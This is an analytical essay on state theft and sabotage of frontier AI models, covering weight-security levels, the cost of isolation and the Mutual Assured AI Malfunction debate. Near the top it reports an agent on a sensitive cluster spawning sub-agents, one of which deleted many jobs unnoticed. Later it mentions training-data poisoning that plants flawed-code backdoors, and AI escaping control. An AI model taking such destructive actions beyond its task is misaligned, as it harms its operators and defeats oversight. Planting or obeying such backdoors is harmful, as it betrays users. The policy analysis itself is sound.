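An incident in the August report shows how far Anthropic was from the security it is aiming for. In April 2026, it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the contractors could access for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. But it had not detected the misuse itself, even though the people responsible were contractors rather than an intelligence service.

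In the other incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters. It plans to keep complete logs to close this gap.

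The assessments suggest that a state may not need a top-priority operation. If an ordinary state operation costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of success against a company at SL3, it breaks even when the model is worth $25 million, ignoring any penalty. With a 50% chance of being caught and a $1 billion penalty, the break-even value rises to about $1.3 billion. As long as security stays at this level, the main effect of rising model values should be more attempts by more states, with a much smaller increase in billion-dollar operations.

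Dean's forecast of level 3 for weights in December 2026 was therefore about right, or slightly optimistic. No one has published a comparable assessment of how well the companies protect their algorithmic secrets.

Both companies are trying to improve their defences. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that both were hiring former intelligence officers, and that OpenAI had hired at least one from the CIA. The head of Strider, a company that tracks state-sponsored espionage, said that states now target big technology companies the way they target countries. Former intelligence officers know how such operations work, but they can do little to secure a network that thousands of researchers need to use every day.

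### What state-proof security would take

RAND's 2024 paper set out three main steps towards SL5. Developers would train and study their most valuable models on completely isolated networks. They would physically limit how much data can pass between any machine that holds the weights and the outside world. They would need new hardware that lets people use a model without being able to read its weights, much as banks use sealed devices that sign transactions without revealing their keys. Developers would also need guarded buildings, inspected equipment and strict control over suppliers.

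Limiting the data that can leave a data centre makes a model harder to steal, but it also restricts how many users the developer can serve. Suppose a data centre could send out only one megabyte a second. A thief who used the whole connection would need nearly 12 days to copy a one-terabyte file of model weights, and the developer would probably notice. But the same connection could carry only about 170 answers of a thousand words each per second, far too few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The developer could raise the limit to serve more users, but a thief could then copy the weights faster.

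A model that only a few thousand researchers use needs much less capacity, which makes internal models easier to protect in one important way, at least if staff can work with them inside the isolated network. The most valuable model to steal could therefore also be the cheapest to secure. But researchers do more than query the model. Every day they copy weights between clusters, inspect them, change them and install new software, and each of these tasks is slower if it needs two approvals or an inspection.

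According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen names isolation, stronger control of suppliers and tighter restrictions on staff as the main improvements, and accepts that they could slow the development of models. Anthropic has begun to find out how large the slowdown would be. It launched its moonshot projects in April, and Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices". It considers the first stage broadly complete. The prototype is useful because nobody can sensibly decide whether to accept a slowdown without knowing its size, but it doesn't protect any of Anthropic's current models.

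A company might not be able to reach SL5 alone, even with a working design. RAND thought SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, according to Blockchain News's account of why Anthropic rewrote its policy. An intelligence service knows which methods rival services use, and a government can run background checks that a private employer can't.

### Who pays for it

A rough calculation shows how much slowdown might be worth accepting. If stronger security slows a developer's research by 10%, the developer loses 0.6 months of progress over six months. In the earlier worked example, a close rival that stole a model with a multiplier of 5 gained one to two months in that time. Cutting the chance of theft from 40% to 10% would therefore reduce the rival's average gain by 0.3 to 0.6 months. Considering only the research race, the developer's country would at best break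 even. With a 3% slowdown, the developer would lose less than 0.2 months, and the stronger security would be clearly worthwhile.

This calculation leaves out much of the case for security. The rival would also get the catch-up gain at once, along with help in hacking and perhaps codebreaking. Anyone who stole the model from the rival would have it too. But the calculation does explain why some people who take theft seriously still oppose the strictest measures. If isolation slowed American laboratories by 30%, it could reduce their lead more than Chinese spying would.

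The developer itself has less reason to spend on security, because it bears nearly all of the cost and only part of the loss from a theft. A foreign service that runs the copy in secret doesn't take away the developer's customers, who can keep using the original. The company would suffer embarrassment, lawsuits and perhaps lost government contracts, but others would bear the damage to national security and the harm from any attacks the thief makes with the model.

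Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everybody else $10 billion. Security that lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points would then save the developer $300 million on average and everybody else $3 billion. If the security costs the developer $1 billion in delays, adopting it leaves the developer $700 million worse off, even though the total benefit is more than three times the cost. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a model to secure it loses ground first to its American rivals, and investors and customers will notice the delay much sooner than they notice that a theft was prevented.

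The usual remedies are to pay the company or to require it to act. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do a lot more and should "frankly be required to". She said their spending on security did not match how they describe the risks. Rosen wants the government to give the laboratories classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anthropic wrote that its recommendations would work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were good enough.

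Legally requiring every American frontier developer to adopt the security measures would solve much of the problem between the companies, since none would fall behind another by complying. It would also leave thieves no weakly defended American developer to target instead. The measures would still slow American companies relative to China, unless China accepted similar rules. The government would have to decide how much of the American lead to give up to protect the rest, and for that it would need to know how much the measures slow research. The companies can measure this best, but a company that wants to avoid the requirement has an obvious reason to give a high figure.

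## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: stealing, sabotage and the risk of retaliation

A government can threaten to punish thieves as well as make its companies harder to steal from. But a state that expects to fall permanently behind may accept penalties that would normally deter it. It could also try to sabotage the leader's AI project instead of copying it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that powerful states would sabotage a rival's project if the rival seemed close to dominating everyone else with AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

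### The proposal

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could still destroy the other after being attacked. The theory concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had it might be able to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. In this theory, rivals would therefore sabotage a project to build it before the project succeeded, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start.

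The trigger for sabotage that *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes most clearly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build its successors. The paper says that if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs doing this, disrupting it would clearly be justified. So the ability that makes a model most worth stealing also makes its developer a target for sabotage.

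The paper describes a ladder of escalation. A state starts by spying on the rival's project, then moves to covert sabotage, for example by having an insider tamper with the training. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights at the same level of escalation as covert sabotage, even though theft leaves the developer's model working. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's critique of the proposal, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, wrote that theft is "arguably a type of maiming attack" because states fear the gap between their AI and a rival's, and theft narrows that gap.

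This affects how well a company should protect its weights. Threats to data centres can't deter a terrorist group. Hendrycks and colleagues want security that stops terrorists and criminals, including any who work inside the company, but they consider "superpower-proof" security implausible and think that trying to achieve it could itself provoke a rival. The security they want is perhaps SL4 in RAND's terms, so the leading companies could improve a great deal before anyone had to decide whether to stop there.

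MAIM also depends on states being able to track their rivals' progress in AI, which they would do mostly by spying. A spy who can report on a company's best model may also be able to help steal it, so a government that tolerates the spying accepts some risk of theft.

### Five options for a state that is behind

| Option | What the state gains | What it risks | As the rival nears automated research |
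|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | A better model at once, and faster research if it has the chips | Sanctions or retaliation, if the victim notices and can tell who did it | The prize grows, but only a state with agents already in place can move fast enough |
| Sabotage | Time, because the rival loses some | Sabotage in return, possibly war | Each month of delay costs the rival more progress |
| Build | Models and know-how of its own | Very little, besides the expense | Its own efforts are less likely to be enough |
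| Negotiate | Limits on the rival as well as itself | The rival may cheat | It wants a deal more, and the rival may want one less |
| Wait | It saves its money and its best agents | It may never catch up | The most dangerous choice if the lead feeds on itself |

In the earlier worked example, a follower with no research AI gained 5.4 months by stealing the fivefold model, or 1.9 months if it had only a quarter of the chips for running it. If the follower instead stopped the leader's research for two months, it would win back 3.8 months, regardless of how few chips it had.

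Sabotage suits states that are bad at AI. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney says Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects because it can't otherwise compete. Even China, which might gain only one or two months from a theft, would narrow the gap more with two months of successful sabotage.

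China may still prefer theft to sabotage. A developer may never notice that somebody copied its model, but it will almost certainly notice if its research stops for two months. A stolen model is also useful for hacking or codebreaking, while sabotage doesn't improve the saboteur's own AI. Sabotage could also provoke the victim to retaliate in kind. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued their projects more slowly.

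A state that wants both to steal a company's model and to sabotage the company should steal first. Sabotage would alert the company, and the state would probably lose its agents and access, whereas an undetected theft leaves them in place. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a subtler kind of sabotage, in which an attacker plants text in the training data so that a model later writes flawed code for chosen victims. They think states are unlikely to invest much in sabotaging AI until it becomes central to weapons, but should be expected to after that. A state that steals a model also can't be sure the developer hasn't hidden something in it.

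A state runs the least risk of punishment by building its own models, and it can do this while trying any of the other options. But this may not be fast enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that a government frightened of losing might then cut corners on safety.

Negotiation gets harder as the leader's advantage grows, because the leader has more to give up. The threat of sabotage is supposed to help by giving the weaker state leverage, for example to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but can only demand them by threatening to act when the rival crosses it. Conventional arms control may not help much either, according to papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025). Talks do make getting caught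 stealing more damaging, since a theft could wreck them.

Waiting can be reasonable for a country with nuclear weapons. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people) doesn't disrupt nuclear deterrence, the winner of the race to build it will not rule the world. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States invest in resilience, so that it worries less about who builds AGI first. A weaker state could do the same by making its missiles and command systems harder to disable. But LawAI expects countries to turn to high-risk strategies if AGI does threaten their ability to launch a nuclear strike.

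A state that is a year behind in a steady race can build its own models, distil its rival's, wait, and steal when an opportunity comes up. As the rival gets close to automating AI research and pulling ahead for good, waiting looks worse and theft looks better. If theft fails, or the state has too few chips to benefit from it, the remaining ways to stop the rival are mostly violent or depend on the rival's agreement.

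### Why fear makes penalties bearable

In the earlier examples, a stolen model was worth a few billion dollars because its only benefit was months of progress. A government that fears for its survival would value the model far more. Suppose it values its independence at $10 trillion, roughly half a year of China's economic output, and believes there is a 10% chance that American AI will end that independence. If stealing a model cut that chance to 9%, the theft would be worth $100 billion. A 50% risk of a $10 billion penalty is an expected loss of only $5 billion, so it would do little to deter the theft.

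If the same government put the chance of losing its independence at 0.1%, and theft again cut that chance by a tenth, the theft would be worth only $1 billion for this purpose, which is what a top-priority operation costs before any penalty. Leaders' beliefs about AI can therefore matter far more than the difference between a good research model and a very good one.

Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for an American attempt to use AI to end another state's existence as an independent power. They doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible, but a foreign government could fear it anyway and might think that stopping the United States was worth risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed a willingness to risk annihilation rather than lose.

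American promises might not calm such fears, for two reasons that Patell and Guest identify. First, the United States may have good reason to keep a promise today but gain from breaking it once AI has made it far more powerful. Treaties are hard to enforce against a country that no longer needs to fear any other. Second, American intentions could change, because a new president might have different goals or the same president might become more ambitious as American power grew.

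*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains with a formal model why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide. Say a nuclear first strike costs I to prepare. It succeeds with probability π and brings a gain of V, and otherwise it brings damage of D. A state that waits is safe, so it should strike only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

With I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.5, the gain has to exceed 120. A more destructive war raises this threshold, which is how deterrence works.

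In a race for AGI, waiting doesn't keep a state safe. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers the same damage. If the winner keeps control, the loser gets nothing and has no way to strike back. In a simplified version of the model, where π is the chance that the winner keeps control, the damage is the same either way and drops out. Racing then pays if

V > I / π,

which is only 20 with the same numbers. The danger no longer discourages anybody. This assumes that a second racer doesn't make a disaster more likely, which is doubtful, because two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one. But a frightened government might well reason like this.

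A frightened state is more willing to act, but it should still choose the least risky of the options that would make it equally safe. A secret theft carries less risk than an attack on a data centre, so whether the state chooses theft depends largely on whether it expects to stay hidden.

### What past punishments deterred

A thief is punished only if the victim discovers the theft, works out who was responsible, and decides to retaliate. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these steps are 50%, 60% and 50%. The thief then has a 15% chance of being punished, so a $1 billion penalty has an expected cost of $150 million. The earlier comparison assumed an expected penalty of $500 million, which made an ordinary state operation with a 10% chance of success worthwhile only for models worth more than $5.1 billion. An expected penalty of $150 million lowers that threshold to $1.6 billion.

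The American record suggests that retaliation for state hacking is weak. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Officials called China the leading suspect but announced no sanctions. The United States also spies on foreign governments, which makes it awkward to punish others severely for the same thing.

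Threats seem to have worked better against commercial theft. In September 2015, with the United States threatening sanctions, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Chinese intrusions fell, but the security company FireEye found that the fall had begun in mid-2014, so the indictments or Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military may have contributed. The decline didn't last, and by the end of 2018 the United States was charging more Chinese hackers with stealing from companies on behalf of the state.

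Russia was also caught spying. In 2020 its foreign intelligence service used an update from the software company SolarWinds to get into several American government departments. The Biden administration responded in April 2021 by expelling ten diplomats and imposing sanctions. Less than three years later, the same service was reading the emails of senior executives at Microsoft.

A newer case shows how long state-backed hacking can continue before the state faces any consequences. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how, on 26 August 2026, the Justice Department seized the web domains of two hacking platforms run by a Chinese contractor. The contractor had operated since May 2018, and its customers included China's army and Ministry of State Security. Its targets included NASA and the US Senate, and in 2024 it broke into Energy Department laboratories. Losing some domains after eight years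 is a minor setback, and other groups can build new platforms.

AI is also making attackers harder to identify. In July 2026 somebody used up to eight AI agents to map 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days, and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream, which studied the attack, couldn't tell which model the agents ran on. Lee notes that American developers report criminal use of their models, while Chinese developers don't. An attacker that runs an open-weight or stolen model on its own machines leaves no record with any developer.

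Doubt about who was responsible can delay a response even when the damage is obvious. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing the president's top security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to know where the attack had come from. The quiet theft of a model's weights would put much less pressure on officials to act before they knew who was responsible.

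The past may be a poor guide to how Washington would respond to the theft of its best research model. The theft of personnel records didn't threaten America's position in the world, but the theft of a model that could wipe out its lead in AI might. A president could respond with sabotage, as in AI 2027, or with much tougher chip controls. Wildeford and Delaney mention that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Copying a file damages nothing, so the threat of such a response is far more plausible for sabotage, and a state choosing between theft and sabotage has good reason to consider that difference.

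Past penalties probably wouldn't deter a state that really wanted a research model, though they might put off one that was only mildly interested.

### The critics and the replies

Most published criticism of MAIM concerns whether threats of sabotage would stop anyone. MIRI sets out seven conditions for deterrence to work. Three are about red lines. The threatened state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see when it does, and both must know where the line is. The other four require the threat to be feasible, believable and severe enough, and the threatened state to care about the consequences at all.

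MIRI thinks automated research makes a poor red line because it arrives gradually. If a company lets AI do a bit more of its research each month, its rivals never have an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works with vague lines. For example, nobody has specified how much damage to the American power grid would bring retaliation, and no state has taken the grid down with a cyberattack. They also argue that small acts of sabotage can show where the line is.

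OpenAI's figures partly support both sides. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is slow enough for a foreign government to follow and respond to. David Abecassis, one of the critics, had worried that full automation might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. But the figures don't identify a point at which assisted research becomes a bid for dominance.

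Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. A state that misjudges a company's unreleased models could attack too early or too late. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this danger but say it comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, object that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AI project, since it loses the project whether it gives in or is attacked. This is overstated, because a state that refrains from fully automating AI research keeps its data centres and can still sell ordinary AI. But the objection is stronger if the state thinks sabotage might fail.

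Sabotage might well fail. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a rare success, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If somebody tampers with a model, its developers can go back to a saved copy, and data centres belong to many companies in many places. MIRI concludes that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, and that the threat of a delay would do little to deter somebody who hopes to dominate the world. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, leaving less for research.

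Delaney gives rough odds for each step of the argument. There is a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that it will attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%, though the numbers are one person's judgement. Delaney thinks China may not sabotage American projects if it can keep stealing the leader's weights, because the leader would then never get far enough ahead to frighten it. An obvious weakness of this plan is China's shortage of chips.

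Some critics prefer other ways of keeping the peace. MIRI suggests setting the red line much earlier, around advanced chips and large data centres, which are easier to count than research agents. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Reassurance would also weaken the motive for theft, if states could make it credible.

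### Could better security make states race harder?

If the loser of a race for AGI can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less of a disaster, which reduces the incentive to race. Making the weights impossible to steal would restore that incentive.

In the simplified model above, if coming second is worth S instead of nothing, racing is worthwhile only if V − S is greater than I / π, which was 20. With perfect security, winning might be worth 100 and losing nothing. The difference is 100, so a state races. If theft is easy, winning might be worth only 60, because the lead won't last, and losing might be worth 50. The difference is then 10, so the state doesn't race.

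Weight security could also push the weaker state towards war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing the rivals' best models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney lists stopping short of SL5 among the policies that would make sense for someone who wants MAIM to work.

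The most important of several good replies is that theft puts a dangerous model in more hands. The thief might remove its safeguards, lose control of it, or lose it to another thief. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10% with two holders and about 23% with five.

Theft may also speed up the race it is supposed to calm, because a leader whose lead is shrinking feels less able to pause for safety work. This happens to OpenBrain in the AI 2027 scenario after China steals Agent-2. The companies also compete with each other for customers and staff, and would keep doing so whatever China could steal.

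A state that steals a model but lacks enough chips doesn't get much closer to the leader. Russia lacks the chips, so losing the race is nearly as bad for it when theft is easy as when theft is impossible, and the argument mainly concerns China. The American and Chinese governments also act on what they believe about security. If American officials wrongly think their companies' weights are safe, they will race as hard as they would if the weights were safe.

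At the security levels of late 2026, the replies are much stronger than the argument. Even at SL4, a top-priority Chinese operation would have a decent chance of success. The argument becomes more serious close to SL5, especially if the United States got there suddenly while China thought it was about to fall behind permanently. It would then make sense for the United States to offer China some reassurance along with the better security. Delaney mentions that the United States could write into its models' rules that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, though it might be unwilling to accept that limit.

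### Whether governments believe it

Leaders will take extreme risks to avoid losing an AI race only if they think that losing would be extremely bad. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines which beliefs would make war more likely. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect whoever gets it first to keep the benefits. Clark points out in his newsletter, Import AI, that explaining powerful AI to policymakers could therefore make an attack more likely. Presumably it could also make theft more likely.

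The best evidence that such ideas have reached senior Chinese circles is an essay published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The essay fits with *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026), which reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers.

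It's unclear how much this tells us about the leadership. The essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take the essay's term for an intelligence explosion to mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence.

Fear of American domination gives an official a reason to steal the leading model, but the essay is also about AI escaping human control. An official who fears that has a reason to sabotage the model or negotiate, and should be wary of bringing a copy home and using it to build its successor. If the essay does reflect the leadership's thinking, the leadership may be less inclined to steal the model.

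The two governments have at least started talking. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed to do some "joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail, so it is hard to know what, if anything, the two sides will do.

Chinese companies seem to believe that AI could improve itself. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AI to match people but don't take seriously the idea that it will far surpass them. Delaney likewise thinks influential people in China are more often sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

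Older evidence suggests that Chinese strategists would not care much whether a private company or the American government owned the leading model. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

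An official who believes in AGI but not superintelligence, and so expects AI to do the work of good human researchers, would still find theft attractive and might spend $1 billion to get such a model. But they would have little reason to bomb a data centre or risk a war, because a rival with many good researchers is a familiar problem. Chinese officials could quickly change their minds, as Soviet leaders did after Hiroshima, if an American model did something that nobody in Beijing could explain away.
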